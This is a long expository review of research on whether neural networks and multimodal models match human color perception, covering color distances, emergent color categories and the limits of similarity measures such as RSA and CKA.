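CLIP also matched human ratings well when Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks. They applied RSA and unsupervised alignment to the networks' embeddings and people's similarity judgments of 93 colors. According to Ehab and colleagues, only CLIP models matched people at the fine-grained level. "Fine-grained" here means that the method could match individual colors, not that the networks had human thresholds for telling colors apart, since most pairs among the 93 colors differ a lot.

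The same group found a similar pattern with photographs of objects in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025). CLIP's representations of individual objects matched people's best, with about 20 percent correct, while networks trained on images alone showed no such match. CLIP's advantage is therefore not specific to color. Captions are a likely reason, since they mention the distinctions people care about, but CLIP models are also usually trained on more varied images than other encoders.

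In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) tested three networks trained without captions: a vision transformer and a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, and a third network trained to transfer the style of one picture to another. They compared these with wavelets, which are fixed, untrained filters that measure how an image varies at different scales. They ran the filters on a color space designed to match perception.

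They showed 100 people two pairs of color tiles at a time and asked which pair was more alike. There were 200 such comparisons, and about 12 people answered each one. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Method | All 200 comparisons | 96 built only from disputed pairs | Other 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
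| Convolutional network | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Style-transfer network | 66.0% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Wavelets | 71.0% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of their 200 pairs, the disputed pairs, because the wavelets and the convolutional network strongly disagreed on them. Such pairs are an efficient way to decide which of two methods is closer to people, but they make the less accurate method look worse than it would on ordinary colors. On the other 104 comparisons, the convolutional network was only about six percentage points behind the wavelets. Some comparisons must also have been hard to judge, because even distances in the perceptual color space agreed with the majority only 73 percent of the time.

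The selection does not explain everything. On a random sample of plain colors, the rank correlation between embedding similarity and similarity in the perceptual color space was 0.50 for the convolutional network, 0.42 for the vision transformer, 0.75 for the style-transfer network and 0.95 for the wavelets. Some errors were large. The convolutional network's embeddings of a light brown and a purple were more similar than its embeddings of a light green and a light yellow, but people consistently judged the green and yellow to be more alike.

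Classifying objects creates little need to preserve color distances, since a car can be any color. Style transfer depends on color, which may be why the network trained for it did better. The wavelets, which keep the color information, did almost as well on ordinary RGB values (69 percent agreement), so most of their success did not come from the perceptual color space.

Older multimodal models inherited some color distortions from their encoders. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) reports that LLaVA and InstructBLIP were less sensitive to differences from green than to differences from red or blue, whereas people are sensitive to green. The researchers attributed the models' weaker sensitivity to their vision encoder.

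### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how they read color from a model, in the size of the differences and in the standard of comparison:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Color differences | Standard | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* | Answers | Small | CIEDE2000 | Good |
| *Deep Pursuit of Perceptually Uniform Colour Space* | Output of a trained classifier | Small | CIEDE2000 and human data | Good |
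| Ehab and colleagues | Distances between embeddings | Small | CIEDE2000 | Poor, but the score is doubtful |
| Wickramanayaka and Oizumi | Distances between embeddings | Mostly large | People | Close only for CLIP |
| Nadler and colleagues | Distances between embeddings | Mostly large | People | Poor to moderate |

The choice of networks cannot explain the conflict over thresholds, because the classifier study and Ehab and colleagues' study both included the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. The conflict may arise partly because a trained classifier can give some dimensions of an embedding more weight than others. Suppose one step in hue moves an embedding by 1 unit along one dimension, and one step in saturation moves it by 5 units along another. The step in saturation is then five times as large by plain distance. A classifier that multiplies the first dimension by 5 treats the two steps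 as equal, and a larger weight makes the step in hue easier to detect.

The later layers of a multimodal model can do the same with the output of its vision encoder, so the model could give human-like answers even if distances in its encoder are not human-like. But a trained readout can also add its own structure. If the same classifier produced human-like thresholds from raw pixels, or from a network with random weights, the encoder's training would explain little of the result.

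The size of the color differences also matters. CLIP could place 93 colors correctly relative to one another and still separate the shades near each one too little or too much. A model could also judge small differences correctly but misplace colors that are further apart, which would explain how current models can follow CIEDE2000 on small differences while some older encoders confuse brown with purple.

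CIEDE2000, the standard used for comparison, is better suited to thresholds than to large color differences, but it is still a formula rather than a direct measurement of human perception. A direct test would measure people's thresholds for a set of color patches on a screen, then compare them with one multimodal model's answers about the same colors and the distances between those colors in its encoder.

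Some encoders may also do poorly on flat color patches partly because the patches are unlike the images they were trained on. *Beyond Color Geometry* compared encoders with a model of human color categories, using the 330 chips both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. For one version of CLIP, the correlation rose from 0.40 with patches to 0.56 with spheres. For an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, it hardly changed (0.66 and 0.67).

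### What images teach without words

*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* concludes that models acquired human color distances from the people who produced their training data. Those people took and edited the photographs as well as writing the captions and descriptions, so some human-like structure can come from the images alone.

Santamaria, Wang and colleagues studied variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026). These networks learn, without needing captions, to compress an image into a smaller set of numbers, arranged in channels, and then rebuild the image. The researchers added a constant to one channel, rebuilt the image and checked how its color had changed. In a VAE with three channels, one channel controlled brightness, and the other two roughly controlled the balance of red against green and of blue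 against yellow.

These are also the axes of early human color vision and of CIELAB. Santamaria and colleagues explain the resemblance by the statistics of natural scenes. The three types of cone in the eye give strongly correlated signals, because a bright surface usually excites all of them. The most efficient way to record such signals is to store brightness once, along with two color contrasts. The eye needs an efficient code because it has to send signals through a limited number of nerve fibers, and a network needs one when it has to compress photographs.

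The VAEs of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of image generators, mix color across 4 to 32 channels, but one brightness direction and two color directions could still be recovered. Small steps along a channel mainly changed the color, while larger steps also changed edges and textures.

Two systems that both separate red–green from blue–yellow can still differ, though, in how many steps along one axis equal a step along the other. The evidence is mixed on whether captions help models match human distances. Only CLIP matched people's judgments of the 93 colors, but captions made no clear difference to the thresholds in the classifier study. Perhaps images are enough for a network to learn which small changes in color matter, while words help it arrange colors that are far apart.

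### Whose color vision?

A model that has learned from most people's descriptions should reproduce typical color vision, even when someone asks for another kind. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Ishihara plates, on which colored dots form a number that people with red–green deficiency misread or cannot see. The models could state facts about color vision deficiencies and describe the test, but they defaulted to the answers of people with typical vision instead of reproducing what affected people see.

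This resembles the 93-color experiment, in which GPT-4's ratings matched people with typical vision much better than people with red–green deficiency. But reading Ishihara plates is weak evidence about color distances, because it requires only a coarse distinction between reddish and greenish dots, which is clear from the pixel values. The plates are also widely reproduced with their answers. Asking a model to rate pairs of colors as a color-deficient person would see them could show whether it can shrink red–green differences by the right amount.

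Practical tests show larger gaps between models and people. *ColorBench* (2025) tested 32 multimodal models on tasks such as recognizing, counting and comparing colors, and people outscored every model on each task they took. Most models got more than 60 percent right on simple color recognition. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash were only average at extracting a color code from an image when they did not reason step by step. These models are now old. The tasks also measure counting and reasoning, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model's color distances are wrong.

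Color misleads in the benchmark's illusion and camouflage images, and models did better on these in grayscale, according to The Decoder's *Researchers introduce COLORBENCH to test color understanding in vision-language models*. In a typical color illusion, two identical patches look different because of their surroundings. Mao, Tang and Suhr generated 19,000 realistic images of such illusions for *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* and found perceptual biases in all the multimodal models they studied.

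Such a bias can arise without text about illusions, though such text could also cause it. Santamaria and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained only on low-level image tasks were susceptible to color illusions. A network that has learned to correct for shadows and colored light will misjudge a patch's color when the surroundings falsely suggest either.

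## Do color categories form in networks trained without words?

Researchers can train a neural network on photographs alone and then check where its color boundaries fall, whereas they can't raise a child without language to see which color categories form. Such a network can't name colors, so they have to test for the boundaries indirectly, as they do with infants and animals.

### Boundaries that stay in place

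In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to match colors to three samples and then showed them new colors. The pigeons switched from one match to another at certain hues, and these hues stayed about the same when the researchers changed the samples. de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, adapted this test to ResNet-18, a network trained to sort the ImageNet collection of photographs into 1,000 kinds of objects. They took these steps:

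1. Replace the network's last layer, which chooses the object, with a new one that has four to nine outputs. Leave all the other layers unchanged.
2. Train the new layer to tell apart the same number of narrow bands of hue, evenly spaced around the hue circle. Each image shows the word "color" in one of these hues on a gray background.
3. Show the network 100 hues from the whole circle and record which band it assigns each one to.
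4. Shift all the bands slightly and start again, 150 times for each number of bands.

Most of the network's boundaries stayed near the same hues when the bands moved, and the researchers counted seven. If the network treated hue as an even continuum, the boundaries would have moved with the bands. The network's pattern of shifts overlapped by 74 percent with that of a simulated categorical extreme, a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48 percent with a simulation in which the boundaries moved with the bands. Its representation was therefore closer to categories than to a continuum, but not strictly categorical.

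A second method started from 100 random sets of seven boundaries. For each set, the network trained briefly to group hues from the two ends of each region. Over 40 generations, the method kept and recombined the sets the network learned best. Twelve such searches ended close to the original boundaries, except between green and turquoise.

Ten people, including two of the study's authors, then did a similar task on a tablet. In each of 1,225 trials, they matched a colored ring to one of seven disks. Their category boundaries also stayed largely in place. Both the people and the network had narrow categories between red and yellow and their widest category in green. The researchers describe the agreement as large but give no score for it.

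A boundary can also stay in place because the hue scale is uneven. Suppose hues run from 0 to 12, and appearance changes by 0.25 units per step, except between 4 and 6, where it changes by 4. A learner that matches each hue to the more similar of two samples, at 0 and 10, switches from one sample to the other at hue 5. If we move both samples up by 2, the switch moves only to 5.125.

Some theories describe color categories as this kind of stretching. But de Vries and colleagues used the same standard hue scale for the network and for people, and equal steps on that scale do not look equally large. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the scale, a problem that also arose with the macaques. The boundaries were similar on a different circle of RGB colors, at least when the background's lightness varied, but equal steps on that circle do not look equally large either.

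### What object recognition contributes

To find out whether learning to recognize objects produced the boundaries, de Vries and colleagues tested other versions of the network:

| Training | Color boundaries |
|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | Mostly stable, with regions in hue order |
| Telling natural from man-made scenes, with ImageNet photographs | Some stable, but regions do not follow hue order |
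| Recognizing objects, with each image's hues shifted at random | None clear |
| No training | Noisy, with a slight tendency to be stable |

The second row suggests that the task matters, and the third suggests that the network needs photographs with realistic colors. The colors in the images explain part of the result. When the researchers sorted ImageNet's vivid hues into seven clusters without using a network, many of the cluster boundaries fell near the network's category boundaries. Similar boundaries appeared in the network's first layers. Of five other network designs, all but VGG19 showed categories in hue order.

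The network never learned a color word, but its object labels are human categories. ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, so training rewards the network for telling yellow from orange. One reviewer of an early version pointed out that the labels were the network's only connection to people. The reviewers also asked de Vries and colleagues to weaken claims such as "categories can emerge independent of language development". The team toned down its conclusions and added the experiment with people.

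Useful objects might also shape color categories without labels. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) found four to six apparent categories in each of two monkeys that had worked with colored shapes for nine years, compared with two in control animals. They could not clearly separate the experienced monkeys' categories from effects of uneven color spacing.

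### Choosing the odd color out

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, compared networks with English speakers' names for 209 chips from the World Color Survey grid, using the eight basic terms other than black, white and gray. He trained a linear classifier on each network to pick the odd color out of four images, as in the classifier study of thresholds. He then gave it sets without a correct answer. For example, two images had the color of the chip, one had a typical red and one a typical pink. If the classifier chose the pink image as the odd one, that counted as a vote for calling the chip red.

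Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of the eight colors and gave each chip the category with the most votes. He also tested CLIP with its text network, by checking which of eight sentences, such as "This is a red shape", best fitted the image. These are the highest scores:

| Method | Chips given the same category as by people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical color in RGB | 68% |
| Networks trained on ImageNet objects | 76% |
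| CLIP, image network only | 89% |
| CLIP with its text network | 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision alone accounts for about 80 percent of human color categories and that models trained on images and language account for the rest. But RGB distance alone accounts for 68 percent, as much as one of the two ImageNet networks. According to the project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, distances in other color spaces, including CIELAB, also leave an error of about 30 percent. Training on objects therefore added at most eight percentage points over simple distance.

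The test also supplies the number of categories and a typical color for each, both taken from people. The network only has to determine the boundaries between categories. This is a fair test of those boundaries, but it can't show that a network would form eight categories by itself.

A stricter count gives better evidence for categories in the networks. When Akbarinia counted only results with at least 90 percent confidence, the score for RGB distance fell to a third, while the networks' scores changed little. The networks evidently separate the categories more sharply than RGB distance does, although the trained classifier may contribute to the difference.

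### The same images, different tasks

Akbarinia also tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same four million images, mostly of indoor scenes. The networks differed only in the task they were trained to do. At each network's best layer, agreement with people ranged from 16 to 82 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

Networks trained to recognize objects, classify scenes or divide images into meaningful parts did best. Those trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, did moderately well. Networks trained to remove noise, find edges in the flat image or compress and rebuild images did worse than plain RGB distance.

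Because the images and design were the same, these differences are good evidence that the task matters. The three-dimensional tasks are especially informative about language because a network can learn to estimate depth without any named categories. Color can help the network distinguish a change in brightness caused by a shadow from one caused by a different surface. The moderate scores on these tasks suggest that object labels help color categories form but are not essential.

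Akbarinia's good result for scene classification seems to conflict with the failure of de Vries and colleagues' scene network. That network only had to separate natural from man-made scenes, which may require less information about color than recognizing many kinds of scenes. De Vries and colleagues also took their main results from the last layer, while Akbarinia used the best of six layers, and agreement usually peaked in the middle of the network.

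Stable boundaries do not imply human-like distances either, because the convolutional network that did poorly on color distances in Nadler and colleagues' study was also a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

### Partial membership in a category

If each chip gets only one name, a turquoise can't count as partly green and partly blue. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (July 2026), Igali and Shamoi compared eleven vision encoders with a human standard that allows partial membership. The standard comes from *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model* (2025), a study at a university in Kazakhstan. In its main experiment, 1,071 people assigned 45 hues to categories, with the names in Kazakh, Russian and English. If 70 percent call a hue green and 30 percent call it cyan, its raw membership is 0.7 in green and 0.3 in cyan. Combining hue with saturation and lightness gives 86 categories.

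Each chip then has a list of 86 memberships, and chips with similar lists are close together. Igali and Shamoi used RSA to compare these distances with those in each encoder. But chips that are close in CIELAB also tend to share categories, so an encoder could score well just by matching CIELAB. To remove this effect, they calculated a partial correlation:

partial r = (r_MH − r_MC r_HC) / √[(1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_HC²)]

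M stands for the model's distances, H for the human category distances and C for the CIEDE2000 distances. r_MH is the rank correlation between M and H. The product r_MC r_HC is the correlation we would expect between M and H if CIEDE2000 were all they had in common.

Suppose two encoders both have a correlation of 0.6 with the human categories, and the human categories have a correlation of 0.7 with CIEDE2000. If the first encoder's correlation with CIEDE2000 is 0.5, its partial correlation with the human categories, controlling for CIEDE2000, is 0.40. If the second's is 0.8, its partial correlation is 0.09, because its match with CIEDE2000 explains nearly all of its correlation with the human categories.

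The table gives results for seven of the eleven encoders, with the chips' colors shown on shaded spheres. For the boundary score, Igali and Shamoi sorted the embeddings into clusters and used the adjusted Rand index to compare them with each chip's strongest category:

| Encoder | Training | Boundary score | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
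| MAE, base | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2, base | Matching views of the same image | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B | Recognizing labeled objects | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-B | Matching images and captions | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP 2, large | Matching images and captions | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, large | Matching images and captions | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

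The two masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn without labels or captions, clearly scored highest on both correlations. The boundary scores barely differed, and their margins of error overlapped. Igali and Shamoi suggest that filling in missing pixels forces a network to preserve color. They do not conclude that the training objective explains the lead, because the encoders also differ in training images, size and other details.

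The human standard may also favor MAE, because COLIBRI calculates hue, saturation and lightness directly from RGB values, which MAE learns to reconstruct. Controlling for CIEDE2000 does not remove everything that COLIBRI and MAE share through RGB. Repeating the partial correlation with RGB distance, or distance in COLIBRI's own coordinates, as a second control would show how much of MAE's lead remains.

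COLIBRI also infers many of its category memberships. Participants judged lightness on grays, for instance, so a color's membership in "dark orange" comes from multiplying separate scores rather than from anyone's answer about that color. COLIBRI also has no separate category for brown.

MAE's lead seems to contradict Akbarinia's finding that networks trained to rebuild images lack human-like categories, but the training tasks and the measures both differ. MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image from their surroundings, which may require some knowledge of objects. Akbarinia counted chips on the correct side of a boundary, and MAE had no clear lead on boundaries. Running both tests on both kinds of network would show which difference matters.

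### What captions add

In *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. At every layer, they measured how much a network's response changed between hues of equal lightness. The networks trained with language agreed on color categories after little training. Language amplified minor distinctions already present without it but did not create new ones. The paper is a conference abstract and gives no figures for these effects.

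In the first layer, both groups of networks tended to have categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow. The researchers attribute these categories to efficient coding of the input. Akbarinia found no human-like categories in the first layer, which is compatible with this result because cyan and magenta are not centers of basic English color categories.

Akbarinia gives language a larger role. In one of his examples, a middle layer put almost all purples and pinks in one category, while the text network separated them as people do. He also compared the networks' votes with how consistently British and German adults name colors. The correlation was 0.35 for networks trained on ImageNet and up to 0.63 for CLIP's image network. The British and German results correlated with each other at 0.67.

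But English captions contain "pink" and "purple", so CLIP can learn the English boundary from them. Its advantage on English names therefore does not show that categories in general require language. Captions gave no clear advantage on the COLIBRI standard, which may be because it uses different categories and combines answers from speakers of several languages.

Captions also affect which colors in a scene a network represents best. Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes to read the colors of objects and backgrounds from embeddings of photographs. For encoders trained with captions, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For MAE, which is trained without captions, the gap was at most two points. This difference may arise because captions usually describe objects.

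None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language, because CLIP's training images were also more varied. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes image-only networks trained on the same web images as a CLIP-type model. Testing both kinds of network on the 209 chips would show how much of the 13-point gap between ImageNet networks and CLIP's image network comes from captions.

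Even images without captions can contain words. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, gave networks pictures of printed words. In the two largest DINOv3 networks, which learn only from images, the name of a country's capital was among the ten nearest words for 60 percent of countries. MAE and DINOv2 reached at most 2 percent, so printed words in their training images are unlikely to explain their color results. Web-DINO-1B, one of the networks trained on the same images as a CLIP-type model, scored 0 percent, which makes it a good choice for the comparison.

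Researchers could test whether language can create a color boundary or only strengthen an existing one by training two networks on the same images, with different invented color words in the captions. The first network's words would change at a boundary that an image-only network already has, and the second's would change in the middle of a category. If language only strengthens existing boundaries, the second network should have much more trouble forming the new one.

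## What does matching behavior show about what is inside?

GPT-4's ratings placed 85 of 93 colors correctly relative to the others. To conclude from this that the model contains a color space like ours, we have to assume that the answers do not come from a shortcut, that distances among the model's internal states resemble the distances people report, and that the model uses those internal distances when it answers. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the answers match people's perfectly.

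### Three ways to give the same rating

Suppose three systems rate how different two colors are, from 0 to 7. All of them give a 3 to #FF0000 and #FF8000, a pure red and an orange, but they get there in different ways:

- A formula system converts the codes to CIELAB, which gives about (53, 80, 67) for the red and (67, 43, 74) for the orange. The distance between them is about 40, and a fixed rule turns that into a rating of 3.
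- A name system finds the nearest common name for each code, here "red" and "orange", and bases its rating on how people write about those two colors.
- A learned system has worked out a position for every color from its training data. Its rating depends on the distance between the two positions.

The formula system also computes a position for each color, so having positions does not set the learned system apart. The difference is that the learned positions come from what people write or photograph, and that the system can use them for other tasks, such as naming colors. Further tests would separate the three:

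| Test | Formula system | Name system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare #FF0000 with a darker red, #CC0000 | Small difference | No difference, because both are "red" | Small difference |
| Use pairs on which people and the formula disagree | Agrees with the formula | Depends on what people write | Closer to people |
| Ask in Russian about a light and a dark blue | No change | Larger difference, because the names differ | Probably little change |
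| Give words instead of codes | Cannot answer | Same ratings | Similar ratings |
| Change the internal position of one color | Only ratings change | No position to change | Ratings and names both change |

A real model could combine these methods, for example by looking up a code for a word and then applying the formula, so a pure version of each system is easier to rule out than a mixture. The choice of colors also matters, because a test using only a few vivid colors with different names would barely distinguish the three systems.

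### Which shortcuts do the data count against?

The failure of CIEDE2000 in the 93-color experiment counts against the pure formula system, but not against a formula with a learned correction.

A name system with only the eleven basic terms is unlikely to explain a high number of matches, because it gives all reds the same ratings. Unsupervised alignment could at best match the reds as a group, then pair the individual reds at random. Random pairing gets one color per group right on average, whatever the group's size, because each of ten reds, for example, has a 1 in 10 chance. With eleven groups, we should expect about 11 of the 93 colors to match. GPT-3.5 matched exactly 11. The exact agreement is probably a coincidence, but the result fits a model that distinguishes the color families but not much between the shades within them.

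To match 85 colors, a name system would need roughly 85 different names. This is possible, since web pages list hundreds of color names, and Kawakita and colleagues did not test it. But 93 names make 4,278 pairs, and few people have written about how teal compares with mauve. For most pairs, the system would have to infer how the two colors compare from what people say about each one separately. A system that does this hardly differs from a learned system, which can replace the 4,278 comparisons with three coordinates for each color, or 279 numbers.

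*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same alignment method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two agreed on broad categories but not item by item, so the descriptions seem to have lost some detail. Colors may be easier to describe than materials, but the result suggests that recalling ordinary descriptions would not be enough to match 85 colors.

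### What distances leave undetermined

Even a complete table of distances may not identify the items in it. If three colors are all the same distance apart, all six ways of labeling them fit the table. If only two of the distances are equal, two labelings fit, and if all three differ, only one does. A relabeling that preserves every distance is called a symmetry.

The philosophical puzzle of the inverted spectrum also depends on symmetry. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* describes a version that goes back to John Locke. Tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both call tomatoes red and grass green, so the puzzle is whether anyone could ever detect the difference.

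Similarity ratings could expose the swap unless it is a symmetry of color space. Suppose someone's experiences of red and green are exchanged, while yellow and blue stay as they are. If the four colors were evenly spaced around a circle, all the distances would stay the same. Here are the CIELAB distances for the purest red, green, yellow and blue on a standard screen:

| Pair | Usual distance | Distance after the swap |
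|---|---|---|
| yellow–red | 114 | 66 |
| yellow–green | 66 | 114 |
| blue–red | 176 | 259 |
| blue–green | 259 | 176 |

By these distances, most people would rate yellow as closer to green, and the person with swapped colors would rate it as closer to red. CIELAB is only a rough guide to such large differences, and we could pick duller colors for which the swap changes little. But an undetectable swap has to preserve the similarities among all colors at once, and the irregular shape of color space makes that difficult. Reversing the whole rainbow, for instance, would exchange light, vivid yellows with dark, vivid blues. The psychologist Stephen Palmer analyzed the symmetries of color space in 1999 and concluded that a reversed rainbow would be detectable. Three other transformations might be undetectable, depending on which color categories matter.

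The irregular shape helps rule out only rearrangements of the same experiences. If someone had entirely different experiences with the same relations among them, no rating would reveal it. Palmer called this limit the isomorphism constraint, meaning that behavior can show how experiences relate to one another but not what they are like. In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, Harrison (1999) replied that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations, so the case is not logically possible.

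Rotating all of a network's embeddings together changes nearly every number in them but leaves the distances between them the same. A match in distances therefore doesn't show that two systems store colors in the same way.

The reverse can also happen, with two networks storing the same information at different distances. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example that we can apply to hue. Take four neurons spaced evenly around a hue circle, each responding most strongly to one hue and not at all to hues a quarter turn or more away. Now show the network red, yellow, green and blue, also evenly spaced:

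- If each neuron prefers one of these four hues, each hue activates a single neuron. The similarity between any two hues, measured by multiplying their activations and adding up the products, is 0.
- If the preferred hues lie halfway between the four, each hue activates two neurons. Neighbors such as red and yellow then have a similarity of 0.5, while opposites such as red and green still have 0.

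A linear readout can recover the hue perfectly in both cases, even though the similarity tables differ. So two networks can have a low RSA score without differing in what they can do. This argument applies only to tasks that treat all hues alike, and color naming doesn't treat them alike. Real hues are also not evenly spaced, so the problem is probably smaller for color than for something like compass direction.

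*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that in simple linear networks, RSA reliably reflected whether two networks computed the same function only when constraints on the networks allowed a single similarity table.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Two networks can also get a high RSA score while relying on different features of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed such a case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network to sort photographs into ten categories, and a second on the same photographs with one pixel changed in each. The pixel's position depended on the category, and they placed the pixels close together for categories that the first network represented as similar.

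The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone, since it sorted the images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the researchers put the pixels in unrelated positions.

A network that relied on a small patch in each image also matched recorded activity in the visual cortex of macaques as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

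Dujmović and colleagues had to arrange these coincidences, but they argue that similar ones are common in real data. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes and ships in all three. A network that relies on texture could therefore have much the same distances between these categories as one that relies on shape. Color studies have a related problem, because descriptions of similar colors often share words.

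RSA is a sound way to compare how two networks arrange categories. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that, if noise is handled suitably, a full table of distances captures what information any linear readout could extract. By that standard, the pixel network's high score is correct, since both networks arrange the categories similarly. But the score doesn't show that the networks respond to the same features. Dujmović and colleagues checked this by removing the pixel and testing again. In color studies, the equivalent is to change whatever tends to accompany the color, such as the shared words in descriptions.

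Even untrained networks can get high similarity scores because of the structure of their inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar images tend to produce similar activity in networks with random weights, which raises their CKA score. After a correction for input similarity, two random networks scored 0.43, while a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it scored 0.72.

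With color patches, such a correction could remove too much. RGB distances partly match human ones, so subtracting their effect would also remove some of the human-like structure the researcher is looking for. Reporting scores with and without the correction, next to the score of a random network of the same design, would be more informative.

### What CKA misses

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) propose that a good measure of similarity between representations should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. To test CKA, one such measure, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

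CKA detected no change until 97 percent of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified text as positive or negative had fallen from 80 percent to 63 percent (guessing gives 50 percent).

The reason is that the form of CKA they used depends on the squares of the variances. If the components have variances v₁ to vₙ, from largest to smallest, and we keep only the first k, the CKA between the original and what remains is

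CKA = √[(v₁² + … + v_k²) / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)]

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the 99 removes about half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still √(10,000/10,099), or 0.995. If those 99 components held all the information about color, the reduced representation would have none of it despite the high CKA.

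Other measures have different weaknesses. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible, detected the change when about 85 percent of the components were gone and accuracy was 70 percent. A measure based on canonical correlation detected it when about 55 percent were gone. But by this measure, the seventh layer of one copy of BERT was closer to every other layer in that copy than to the seventh layer of another copy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well in the wider tests, so it would be a useful second measure for studies of color.

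Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* that in some cases they could change the CKA value greatly without much effect on what the network does.

For example, a layer could store lightness, red–green, blue–yellow and the length of the color's name as four uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance. Its linear CKA with the three color dimensions would be 0.87. If the layer multiplied the name length by 10 and the next layer divided it by 10, the network would give exactly the same answers, but the CKA would fall to 0.02.

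Training can unintentionally produce uneven weighting of this kind. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how complex the feature is. As a result, RSA scores between networks did not depend only on which tasks the networks shared. A language model could likewise represent color weakly compared with other properties of a word and still use it to answer questions about color.

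### Are networks good models of color vision?

These criticisms are part of a wider debate about whether networks can explain human vision. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA cannot establish that a network works the way the brain does. In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that networks classify objects fundamentally differently from people, and that researchers test networks less rigorously than they test people. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* adds that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for the results of most psychology experiments on vision.

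De Vries and colleagues, who had found stable color boundaries in an object-recognition network, replied in *A deep new look at color* (2023). They attribute to Bowers and colleagues the view that the brain processes color and shape in strictly separate streams, and they reject it. People use color boundaries to separate objects from their surroundings, so a network that learns color while recognizing objects is a reasonable model to study.

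Researchers also point to similarities inside the networks. Many of the networks' artificial neurons are double-opponent, like some cells in the primate visual cortex. Double-opponent units respond to color contrast between neighboring areas, such as red next to green.

De Vries and colleagues largely agree that tests of networks have lacked rigor, but they say that their own comparison of networks trained on objects and on scenes is more than a correlation. This is a good reply, because they changed the training task and observed the effect. Still, the comparison is evidence about which training produces color categories in networks, and the brain could have acquired similar categories in another way. Akbarinia's later success with networks trained on scenes also makes it doubtful that object recognition is necessary.

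### Color information that a model does not use

A network can also contain a good arrangement of colors that has no effect on its answers. For example, a language model given two hex codes might compute a position in color space for each one, but base its answer only on a direct comparison of the digits.

Even if the model did not use these positions to produce its ratings, a linear probe would still find them. The positions would also correlate with the ratings, because both depend on the same codes. More probing could not show whether the model uses the positions, since every result would fit either possibility. Researchers can find out by changing only the positions and checking whether the ratings change.

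High probe accuracy, such as Loyola and colleagues found for warm and cool colors, shows only that the information can be read from a model's internal states, not that the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues went further by steering Llama, but they did not test whether the model's similarity judgments depend on the distances between its color states.

If a model rates the difference between red and yellow as 5 and the difference between orange and yellow as 3, a researcher could test whether the ratings depend on the distances between the colors' positions in the hidden state. The researcher would give the model the codes for red and yellow but move the color part of the hidden state for red halfway toward orange. The rating should fall to about 4 if it depends on distance, but stay at 5 if the model compares the digits in the codes. As a control, a change of the same size in a direction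 unrelated to color should have little effect.

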